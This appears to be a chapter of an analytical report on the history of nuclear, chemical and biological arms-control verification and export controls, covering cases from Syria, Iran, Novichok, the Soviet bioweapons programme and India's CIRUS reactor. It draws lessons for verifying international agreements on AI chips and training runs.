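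Around 2001, Syria began building a reactor at Dair Alzour, in its eastern desert, with North Korean help. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs of the interior, and Israel bombed the building in September 2007, before the reactor had started. The United States did not give its evidence to the IAEA until April 2008. By the time inspectors arrived in June, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new building. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium, but Syria refused further visits, and the IAEA took until 2011 to conclude that the destroyed building had very likely been a reactor. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. In 2025, after the Assad government fell, Syria's new leadership agreed to let inspectors visit suspected sites.

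### Iran

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. Iran had been working on enrichment in secret since 1985. The rules Iran then followed did not yet require it to declare the unfinished plant, but inspectors soon established that it had failed to report uranium imports and experiments. The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed a second enrichment plant, inside a mountain at Fordow, which their intelligence agencies had been watching. Iran had told the IAEA about the plant only days before.

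The 2015 nuclear deal capped Iran's stock of enriched uranium at 300 kg and its enrichment level at 3.67 per cent. Iran applied the Additional Protocol, and inspectors monitored the whole supply chain, from uranium mills to workshops that made centrifuge parts. A dispute over access to a suspicious site could last no more than 24 days. The IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main limits, and no secret enrichment plant from this period has been found. In 2018 Israeli agents stole an archive of Iran's earlier weapons work, which helped lead inspectors to uranium traces at sites Iran had never declared. The traces came from old activities, so they are better evidence of concealment before the deal than of cheating under it.

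The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits a year later, stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021 and began enriching uranium to 60 per cent that April. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and reported the growth of the enriched uranium stockpile every few months.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit it on 13 June, but Israel attacked Iran that day and the visit never took place (Libnanews, *Iran*, 2026). The United States later joined the strikes. More than a year afterwards, the IAEA still did not know the plant's precise location, according to a joint Western statement (UK Government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, 2026).

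Inspectors' access to Iran's nuclear sites partly recovered and then declined again. In September 2025 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, agreed on new inspection procedures with Iran in Cairo, and by November the IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities. A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed an interim memorandum, and Grossi said that inspections would resume (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). But *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) describes a quarter in which inspectors visited only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. In September the board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. In November the IAEA wrote that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted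 nuclear material (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*).

The main concern is Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which the IAEA estimates was 440.9 kg on the day of the first attack. That amount contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA usually aims to detect a diversion of such material within a month, but by the end of November 2026 inspectors had not seen this stock for more than 17 months. Grossi told the Security Council in October that the IAEA had found no sign of Iran repairing the damaged plants. Satellite images can support that finding, but they can't show whether Iran has moved the containers.

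Iran argues that inspection would help its attackers. Its deputy foreign minister suggested that the IAEA's request for access to the damaged sites was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). He ruled out access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met. On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA must first condemn the strikes, according to JNS's *Iran*. Tehran has also accused Grossi of passing information about its sites to Israel and the United States, according to Savage Minds' *Iran's Nuclear Standoff*.

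That accusation has not been confirmed the way the one about UNSCOM later was. The worry about damage reports is still reasonable, because anyone planning another strike would want to know what survived the last one. As with Iraq, the refusal is therefore weak evidence about where the uranium is.

### Declared and undeclared sites

| Hidden activity | Approximate start | Exposed | Who exposed it |
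|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's calutrons | Early 1980s | 1991 | A defector, then inspectors |
| North Korea's extra plutonium separations | 1989 | 1992 | Inspectors |
| Libya's centrifuge programme | Mid-1990s | 2003 | Intelligence agencies |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | Intelligence agencies |
| Iran's enrichment programme | 1985 | 2002 | An exile group |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 | 2009 | Intelligence agencies |

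Inspectors made the first discovery only in North Korea, where they could check their samples against a declared amount of plutonium at a declared site. In the other cases, they had no reason to look in the right place until they received a tip, although their measurements often confirmed the tip and revealed more.

Enrichment has become easier to hide since Iraq built its calutrons, because a small centrifuge plant could fit inside an ordinary warehouse. Miller estimates that a plant able to enrich enough uranium for about one bomb a year would need roughly 500 square metres of floor and less than 100 kilowatts of power, and would release very little into the air.

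Checking declared sites makes secret plants harder to use. If inspectors can account for all the declared uranium, a state that wants a bomb must also find uranium elsewhere and process it in secret, which involves more people and purchases that an intelligence agency might notice. An agreement that counted AI chips would have the same effect, provided the count covered nearly all of them from the start.

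The IAEA depends partly on tips from governments to find undeclared nuclear activity, and those governments have aims of their own. The United States gave the agency the satellite images of North Korea's waste sites and the forged Niger documents. It withheld its evidence on Dair Alzour until seven months after Israel had destroyed the reactor, when inspectors could no longer examine the building.

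## Chemical and biological weapons treaties

Nuclear inspectors track a few rare materials that most industries never use, whereas chemical and biological weapons can be made with equipment and ingredients found in ordinary factories. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague to verify compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. A state that suspects a violation of the 1972 treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action, including action against itself.

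### Schedules and industry inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, whether or not the treaty lists it. The negotiators also sorted the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called *schedules*, to decide which plants inspectors should visit.

| Category | Example | Civilian use | Yearly amount that opens a plant to inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
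| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none outside research and medicine | Any, at declared sites |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | 10 kg to 10 tonnes, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics | More than 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many | Much of the chemical industry | More than 200 tonnes |

States declare the relevant plants every year. In a normal year, OPCW inspectors visit about 240 of the roughly 5,000 industrial sites open to them, usually on two to five days' notice. They compare the equipment and records with the declaration and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. At that rate, they would visit an average site about once every twenty years, though they visit Schedule 2 plants much more often. The thresholds suit the negotiators' main concern, an arsenal of hundreds or thousands of tonnes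 for battlefield use. A workshop making a few kilograms would escape routine inspection unless its government declared it.

Managed access protects the host's other secrets. In a challenge inspection, the host can put away papers, cover equipment and switch off screens that have nothing to do with the treaty. It can also let the inspectors pick some rooms at random instead of showing them all. Samples are a particular worry because a full chemical analysis could reveal a firm's secret ingredients, so inspectors can set their instrument to report only matches with a library of chemicals relevant to the treaty. With this information barrier, the instrument can't report a new weapon that isn't in the library.

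### The inspection nobody has requested

Any member can demand a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and the host has no right to refuse. The OPCW's council can stop an abusive request if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country. The host may then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site, although they can check departing vehicles once they reach the perimeter.

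No state has requested such an inspection, even though the United States has publicly accused several members of violations. An accuser has to say where to look, which may expose an intelligence source. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the suspected state used the delay to move a small stock, that state can claim to have been cleared. It can also retaliate by demanding to see one of the accuser's secret sites. States are also reluctant to confront those with powerful protectors, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe, which makes a request even less likely.

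The United States also weakened the right to request an inspection. Its 1998 law on the convention lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty allows no such refusal. The right may still deter some cheating, but each year without a request probably makes the threat of inspection less believable.

### How industry came to accept inspectors

In 1984 the United States proposed chemical inspections at any time and place, but in 1991, as in the INF talks, it asked for weaker rules to protect its own secrets. From the late 1980s, many governments held trial inspections at chemical plants and reported the results to the negotiators in Geneva. Britain also practised challenge inspections at its own military sites, and found that hosts could usually protect secrets and still answer the inspectors' questions about chemical weapons. These trials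 shaped the rules on managed access, but they were a fairly easy test because the inspectors generally came from the host's own country and had no reason to spy.

Chemical firms took part in the trials and advised on the drafting. They had reason to want a treaty because Iraq had bought ingredients for its chemical weapons from Western companies, and the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands, had already damaged the industry's reputation. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries backed a ban.

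The treaty also penalized countries that stayed outside it, because members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members after three years. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's main association supported the treaty and warned that rejection could cost its members up to $600 million a year in exports. Firms that might have led the opposition thus had a commercial reason to accept inspectors.

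### Declared stocks and hidden ones

Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, mostly Russian and American, and inspectors verified the destruction of all of it. The United States finished last, in July 2023, eleven years after the treaty's final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated so many declared weapons of mass destruction under international inspection, but the record on undeclared weapons is much worse.

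Syria joined the convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people and led the United States to threaten air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed. OPCW (2026) reports that inspectors also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared.

The declaration soon proved unreliable. Inspectors found traces of undeclared nerve-agent chemicals at a military research site, and the government kept changing its account. Its forces also continued to use sarin and chlorine. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW investigation in 2017, and OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Destroying the declared stock still kept a large quantity of chemicals out of the war. But if Syria had hidden only one per cent of 1,300 tonnes, those 13 tonnes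 would have filled more than 200 of the larger rockets used at Ghouta, which held about 60 kg of sarin each.

After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new government invited the inspectors back. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of them the same types that had carried sarin at Ghouta and in two attacks in 2017, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Al-Monitor's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapons* (2026) reports that in June, Syria declared another production facility, two storage sites and another chemical used to make nerve agents. Members restored Syria's rights in July.

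In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that the bombs were empty and that 19 of 26 questions about the original declaration remain open. In November, the OPCW's head announced the discovery of more equipment probably connected with chemical weapons, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. The inspectors had also received information about more than 100 further sites they planned to visit, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*.

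Inspectors had known for a decade that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not find the missing weapons until a new government took power and wanted them found.

The Novichok nerve agents exposed a different gap. Soviet chemists developed them in secret. One of them, Vil Mirzayanov, revealed the programme in the early 1990s, but the negotiators left the agents off the schedules. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stock of chemical weapons. Less than six months later, someone used a Novichok agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury. A local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after exposure to the agent in a discarded perfume bottle.

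Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. The OPCW identified the poison at Britain's request, but Britain did not request a challenge inspection in Russia. In 2019 members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the treaty was signed. The agent that poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2020 was from the same family but was not on the list. It was still illegal because the treaty bans chemicals according to their purpose. Routine inspections of large plants had almost no chance of finding the small amounts used in these poisonings.

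### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention also defines what it bans by purpose. States may keep dangerous microbes for vaccines, medicine or protection against attack, but only in types and amounts that such work justifies. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the negotiations ended, partly because it saw little military use for them. It therefore thought it had little to lose from a ban that nobody could verify.

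The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, which made medicines and vaccines and also served as cover for weapons work. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected an accident at the plant, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In the early 1990s, a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson worked out where the victims had been on the day of the release. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant, a pattern that contaminated meat could not explain.

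The scale of the programme became clear only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. A second senior official, Ken Alibek, reached the United States in 1992. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) treats the case as evidence that a treaty should not rely on states' own reports. The case supports that conclusion, but it doesn't prove that inspectors would have found the weapons work, since much of it took place in institutes that also did real civilian work.

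Britain and the United States confronted Moscow in private and were allowed to visit four sites in January 1991. The visitors saw equipment and buildings that made little sense for civilian work, but their hosts denied having a weapons programme. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop. That September the three governments agreed to visit one another's sites, beginning with non-military ones.

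British and American teams visited Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams then visited sites in the United States and Britain. The Russians claimed that a former American weapons plant, by then owned by the drug company Pfizer, still had military capacity. The three governments never agreed on rules for visiting military sites. Russia wanted equal access to Western ones, while Britain and the United States mainly wanted to confirm that the Soviet programme had ended. The visits stopped, and Russia's main military biological institutes stayed closed to both countries. The visits did not give Britain and the United States the assurance they wanted, even though defectors had told them where to look.

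### The protocol of 2001

From 1995, members of the convention negotiated a protocol, a supplementary treaty that would have required declarations and inspections. By 2001 the chairman had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes (work on protection against biological attack), their highest-security laboratories and many vaccine plants. A new organisation would have visited some declared sites at random, asked for clarification of doubtful declarations and investigated suspected violations.

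In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft verification protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention and said that further changes would not make it acceptable. American officials argued that inspectors would have little chance of catching a violator. A biological weapons plant can be small and use the same fermenters (tanks for growing microbes) as a vaccine plant. It also doesn't need to keep a large stock, because a milligram of bacteria that doubles every half-hour would in theory grow to a kilogram in 20 doublings, or ten hours. A violator could destroy its stock before an inspection and grow more afterwards.

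The officials also feared that the protocol would expose honest states' secrets. Drug firms could lose trade secrets, and details of American biodefence could show an enemy which attacks the country was unprepared for. By this reasoning, the protocol would have done most of its harm to states that complied.

Supporters replied that the protocol did not have to detect every violation. A violator would have had to file false declarations and then defend them to visiting experts, who could ask why a small vaccine plant needed so much capacity or such strict containment. UN inspectors in Iraq had uncovered part of a biological programme by noticing that the country had imported far more bacterial growth medium than its hospitals could use. Those inspectors, however, had much greater powers than the protocol offered. Supporters also pointed out that the text provided for managed access, and that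 American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits and then complained that the result was too weak.

In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects that both supporters and opponents of inspections could cite. In one, a Pentagon team had bought ordinary equipment without arousing suspicion and built a small plant that could have made biological weapons, which supported the claim that such plants are hard to detect. But the projects also looked much like the activities the convention was meant to prevent, and critics thought the US government opposed inspections partly to keep the projects secret. Both readings are plausible. A defensive programme has legitimate secrets to protect, but other states need some access to tell whether it is really defensive.

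### A new round of talks

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a working group to strengthen it, which decides by consensus. In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN that the United States would pioneer "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, saw an unexpected political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* is more sceptical, and the evidence so far supports that view. At a meeting in Geneva that December, American officials suggested using AI to help states fill in declarations, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA, but they did not explain how AI would verify compliance.

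By the end of August 2026, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). This figure overstates their progress, because the remaining text includes the hardest questions and no paragraph binds any state until all states agree on the whole report. Iran and Russia had raised objections in recent sessions, and the United States had questioned a reference to legally binding verification. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a continuing dispute over export controls on biological materials and technology.

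The group's last scheduled session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that the process could collapse without an agreement. An agreement would set up bodies for scientific advice and international cooperation, and another working group to discuss verification, but it would not create an inspectorate.

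### Technology, industry or politics

Biotechnology is harder to inspect than chemistry, but this only partly explains the different outcomes. Chemical inspectors can't reliably find small quantities either. In 1997, American opponents of the chemical treaty also argued that cheats would escape and honest firms would lose secrets, but the Senate approved it. Britain and other European countries with large drug industries were ready to accept the biological protocol in 2001, although inspectors there would have faced the same technical problems.

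Industry's attitude influenced Washington. Chemical firms had helped to design their inspections and stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the treaty. American drug firms accepted investigations of suspected violations but opposed routine visits, and the protocol offered them little in return. They also had more to lose from sampling, because a rival could grow its own supply from a few cells of a microbe that a firm had spent years improving, whereas a sample of an industrial chemical reveals less about how to make it cheaply.

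Politics mattered too. In 1990 Washington and Moscow had agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons, and each wanted to watch the other do it. The United States had no biological weapons to trade for Russian reductions, and the failed visits gave it little reason to expect honest answers from Russia. Daley also blames the protocol's failure on disputes over commercial confidentiality, biodefence and export controls, but accepts that the technology made those disputes harder to resolve. This is the most convincing account, although two treaties are too few to show how much each cause contributed.

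A very large AI training run resembles bulk chemical production, because it needs a big site and many specialised parts, and a treaty can set a threshold for it. Model weights are more like a microbial culture, because one hidden copy is enough to make more. Inspectors enforcing a threshold on training would therefore have little chance of finding a stolen or secretly kept model, just as the OPCW's visits to large plants could not reveal a perfume bottle of nerve agent.

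The Novichok case is also a reason not to rely on a fixed list. Daley warns that more efficient algorithms could allow a training run that stays below an agreed threshold to produce the abilities the threshold was meant to prevent. A ban defined by purpose would still apply to such a model, but inspectors would need a way to find it other than the threshold.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend the OPCW as an institutional model for AI, especially for its work with industry. Most OPCW industry inspections concern chemicals with civilian uses, which weakens the paper's contrast between AI chips and sarin, a chemical with no civilian use. A larger difference from the chemical industry is that an inspector could remove AI developers' most valuable secrets, like those of drug firms, in a very small sample. Trial inspections would therefore have to show that inspectors can work without taking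 samples. Developers would also need a reason to take part, and the nearest equivalent to the incentive in the chemical treaty's trade rules would be to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept inspection.

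## Supplying dual-use goods under conditions

The idea of selling only to countries that accept inspection comes from the nuclear trade, which at first did not require inspection. From 1946 to 1954 American law barred sharing nuclear technology with other countries. The Soviet Union and Britain tested bombs anyway, and in his Atoms for Peace speech in December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology instead. A 1954 law then allowed exports to countries that promised to use them peacefully.

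Acton's *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology* distinguishes three policies an advanced country can adopt towards a new nuclear technology. It can develop the technology and refuse to share it, develop it and sell it under conditions, or decline to develop it and urge others to do the same. The United States has tried all three, and has applied the third to reprocessing since 1976. The usual argument for selling under conditions is that a customer who is turned away may buy from a less careful supplier or build the plant alone, without inspectors. The usual argument against it is that the customer learns from the technology it buys.

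### What a supplier can ask for

| Protection | What it gives the supplier | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful-use pledge | Grounds for complaint if the goods serve a weapon | The two sides may understand "peaceful" differently |
| Inspection rights | A chance to find diversion | They may cover only the supplied goods |
| Consent rights | A veto over re-export, enrichment or reprocessing | The recipient can ignore the veto |
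| Right of return | A claim to the goods after a breach | The recipient has to hand them over |
| Control of fuel and spare parts | The power to stop later deliveries | Another supplier may replace them |
| Withholding the most sensitive component | The recipient never holds the key technology | The recipient may steal or develop it |

Most of these protections now appear together in American nuclear agreements. *A New Approach to Civil Nuclear Cooperation Policy* (Ford, 2019) lists what the law requires of a buyer, including IAEA safeguards, physical protection, and American consent before the buyer enriches, reprocesses or passes on what it received. Christopher Ford was then the State Department official responsible for negotiating these agreements. At the time, only two partners had also made a legally binding promise not to enrich or reprocess at all. One already had a law against doing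 so, and the other could not buy from anyone else.

A right of return is hard to use after a violation, because a radioactive reactor is difficult to ship back. It works better when returns are a routine part of the supply arrangement. Russia supplies fuel for Iran's Bushehr power station on condition that Iran sends back the used fuel, which contains plutonium.

The European company Urenco supplies centrifuges to enrichment plants in the United States and France as a "black box", so the operators can run the machines without learning their classified design. The design can still be stolen. Acton notes that Pakistan, Iran and North Korea all use centrifuges based on technology stolen from Urenco. A black box also doesn't control what the customer enriches, so the supplier still needs inspections.

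### A reactor for India

On 28 April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as part of the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. The reactor, later called CIRUS, was a version of Canada's NRX. Canada paid to design and manufacture it and supervise its installation, and sent experts to train the Indian staff, while India provided the site, labour and local materials, according to Nonpro Archive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* puts the total cost at about $17 million, of which Canadian aid covered $9.5 million. The United States supplied the heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a chain reaction.

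India promised Canada that it would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and it gave the United States a similar promise about the heavy water. The suppliers had little other protection, since the IAEA did not exist until the following year and neither supplier had secured a veto over reprocessing.

The design also gave the suppliers little leverage over India once the reactor was running. The reactor did not need enriched uranium, which India could not make, and it did not use up heavy water the way it used up fuel. The Carnegie Endowment (2006) states that Canada and the United States each supplied half of the first fuel, whereas the 1956 agreement provided for fuel from Canada or India. India soon made its own fuel and could later argue that the plutonium had come from Indian uranium.

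CIRUS started up in July 1960. A reactor of this type makes roughly one gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat it produces. Running at 40 megawatts for 60 per cent of the time, CIRUS would have made about 9 kg a year, slightly more than the 8 kg the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb. India built a plant nearby to separate the plutonium.

### How the terms failed

The suppliers had several warnings. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* (2022) reports that Canadian inspectors who visited CIRUS in June 1968 were alarmed by data suggesting that India was moving towards a nuclear device. Around the same time, a Canadian official overheard a researcher at the site discussing the electrical conductivity of fine gold wire with someone from the defence ministry. Such wire can be used in nuclear weapon detonators, but the official understood its importance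 only after the test. India stopped publishing statistics on its plutonium production in about 1970.

By then the governments disagreed about what "peaceful" meant. American scientists had promoted nuclear explosions for digging canals and harbours, and India claimed the right to develop explosives for such purposes. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it would not regard the use of CIRUS plutonium in any explosive as peaceful. In October 1971 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, warned Indira Gandhi that a test would force Canada to reassess its cooperation. Gandhi called his concern "hypothetical", according to *India, Pakistan and the Middle East*, an account by the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility, which campaigns against nuclear power.

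American intelligence did little to follow up. The National Security Archive's *The Nixon Administration and the Indian Nuclear Program, 1972-1974* (2011) reproduces an estimate from August 1972 that put the odds that India had decided to test at "roughly even". According to the official review after the test, the same evidence had justified odds of 60–40 in favour. After the estimate, reporting declined for 20 months because the White House had other priorities. In 1973 the American Atomic Energy Commission's representative in India grew suspicious when Indian officials kept him away from people and laboratories, but Washington did not pursue his report. No one asked the analysts of satellite photographs to look for preparations in the desert where India planned to test.

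India exploded a device made with CIRUS plutonium on 18 May 1974 and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. In *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent the same day, the American diplomat Schneider (1974) told his ambassador that India did not accept Washington's reading of the heavy-water agreement. Two weeks later, the US embassy in Ottawa told the State Department that Canadian experts estimated India's stock of weapons-grade plutonium at 50 to 100 kg, probably near the top of that range (US State Department, 1974). That would be enough for 6 to 12 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

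The Carnegie Endowment calls this cheating and points out that India now admits it was testing a weapon design. India had a legal defence because neither agreement mentioned explosives, but the defence was weak in substance because, years before the test, both suppliers had explained how they interpreted the agreements. Closer monitoring would have given the suppliers more time to protest, but it could not have settled what the pledge meant. American diplomats in India had also judged in 1972 that outside pressure would not change the government's mind.

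Canada had obtained better terms for the power station it helped India build in Rajasthan, where the IAEA began applying safeguards in September 1971. Canadian inspectors still privately suspected that some fuel had gone towards weapons. They knew that several fuel bundles had left the reactor after an unusually short time. Removing fuel early is wasteful if the aim is electricity, but it produces plutonium better suited to bombs. The operators could also change the fuel while the reactor was running, which made it harder to track. The embassy reported no proof of diversion.

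### The suppliers organise

Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India at once. Its withdrawal delayed the second Rajasthan reactor until 1981, according to the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility (1996), but India later built more reactors of the Canadian type by itself. The Soviet Union replaced, under safeguards, some of the fuel and equipment that Canada had stopped sending. The loss of Canada as a supplier therefore slowed India's nuclear programme and raised its costs, but did not stop it.

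In December 1974 Canada announced stricter terms for all its customers. Customers had to rule out nuclear explosives of every kind, accept safeguards for the lifetime of the goods, and get Canadian consent before reprocessing. The terms also covered any material customers produced with Canadian equipment. Pakistan, which already had a Canadian power reactor, refused the ban on explosives, and Canada ended cooperation with it a year later.

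A supplier that imposes strict conditions alone mostly loses customers to other suppliers. In 1975 seven exporting states, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common terms. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its guidelines, published in 1978, list goods that members should export only under safeguards and urge restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and each government issues its own export licences.

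The group did not at first require *full-scope safeguards*, which cover all of a recipient's nuclear material and not just the supplied goods. Without them, a country can keep its imports under inspection and still make bombs in a plant it built itself. The United States required them in its Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. *CIRUS Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement* (Leventhal, 2005) attributes that law to CIRUS and the disclosure of America's part in it. The other members adopted the requirement only in 1992, after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

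The American law soon affected Tarapur, an Indian power station that the United States had built and promised to supply with enriched fuel. India refused full-scope safeguards, so American deliveries ended in the early 1980s and France took over the supply. India kept safeguards on Tarapur but never accepted them on all its nuclear facilities.

In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope condition, largely at Washington's urging. India had agreed to place many of its civilian reactors under safeguards and to close CIRUS, which shut down in 2010. Canada also resumed exports. India objected when Canada asked to monitor their use, and the two governments settled for a joint panel, as GPS Daily reported. The restrictions had raised the cost of India's nuclear programme for more than thirty years, but other states may have noticed that they ended without India giving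 up its weapons.

Ford argues that American terms are always better for non-proliferation than a rival supplier's, so Washington should not lose sales by asking for too much. His comparison is sound where another supplier is ready to sell, but it leaves out the possibility that nobody sells. He accuses Russia and China of using lax terms to win customers. The suppliers' group is meant to prevent competition through looser terms, but its consensus rule lets any member block stricter ones.

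### Ground stations without rockets

Communication satellites gave the United States a chance to share the useful part of a technology while withholding the dangerous part. In 1964 it joined a group of mostly allied countries in founding INTELSAT, a consortium that owned and ran a worldwide satellite network. Members built ground stations on their own territory to send and receive signals. American and British engineers taught foreign operators how to run the stations, even specifying which books to keep on the shelf.

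A satellite launcher has much in common with a long-range missile. Between 1965 and 1983, INTELSAT launched all its satellites from a site in Florida, and the United States restricted exports of launch equipment. A country could therefore join INTELSAT without learning to build a rocket. Membership also gave it cheap access to satellites and a share of the profits, so it had less reason to pay for a rocket of its own.

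The ground stations carried some military risk. In 1972 the US defence secretary, Melvin Laird, objected to selling station equipment to China because it would improve the Chinese army's communications. But a station was of limited use without the satellites, which INTELSAT controlled. By 1979 the Soviet Union, Cuba and Romania were using such stations. The United States welcomed this because it wanted its Soviet rival inside a US-dominated network.

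That dominance depended on a technological lead of several years. The American member at first held about 60 per cent of the votes and later accepted 40. European governments resented the arrangement, especially after the United States agreed to launch a Franco-German satellite only if it did not compete commercially with INTELSAT. France led the development of a European rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979 and was launching INTELSAT's satellites within a few years. American control slowed the spread of launchers, but it also gave France a reason to build its own.

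### Milling machines for Leningrad

From about 1950, the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to communist countries through CoCom, an informal committee in Paris. It kept lists of weapons, nuclear goods and dual-use industrial goods that members agreed not to sell without the others' consent. CoCom had no treaty or inspectors, and each government licensed and policed its own companies.

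In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Japanese electronics company, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large computer-controlled milling machines. They could move a cutting tool in several directions at once, as shaping a smooth ship's propeller requires. CoCom's rules barred their export, but the company told the Japanese authorities it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the electronic controls. The machines went to a shipyard in Leningrad, where the Soviet navy could use them to make quieter submarine propellers.

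CoCom learned of the sale in December 1985, when a former employee of the Japanese trading firm involved wrote to the committee. Toshiba Machine denied the accusation, and the Japanese government accepted the denial until the United States supplied more evidence. The scandal became public in 1987. Toshiba's chairman and president resigned, and the US Congress banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company for three years.

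The machines stayed in Leningrad. The harm is hard to measure, since Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived, partly because an American spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could track them. Still, the sale earned about $17 million, and some American estimates put the cost of regaining the lost advantage in the billions. A government weighing the companies' gain against the whole alliance's loss would not have approved the sale, but the decision lay with managers who had to consider only the gain and the chance of being caught.

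CoCom dissolved in 1994, after the Cold War. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has more members, including Russia, but none of them can veto another's exports. Members share information and maintain common control lists, which they can change only by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used this rule to block updates to the lists.

### Counting agreements and weapons programmes

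Individual cases can't show whether civilian assistance usually makes weapons more likely, so political scientists have compared many countries over time. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a bomb, after controlling for influences such as wealth, military disputes and alliances. The association was strongest for countries facing a security threat. He argues that civilian help lowers the cost of a bomb and makes leaders more confident that they can build one.

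About 80 per cent of the countries that began weapons programmes had received civilian aid first. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The four that had not were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, which started before such aid was available. From the 1960s onwards, nearly every country with enough industry to consider a bomb also had a cooperation agreement, so there are few comparable countries without one. Only about twenty countries began programmes, so reclassifying two of them would change the share by about ten percentage points.

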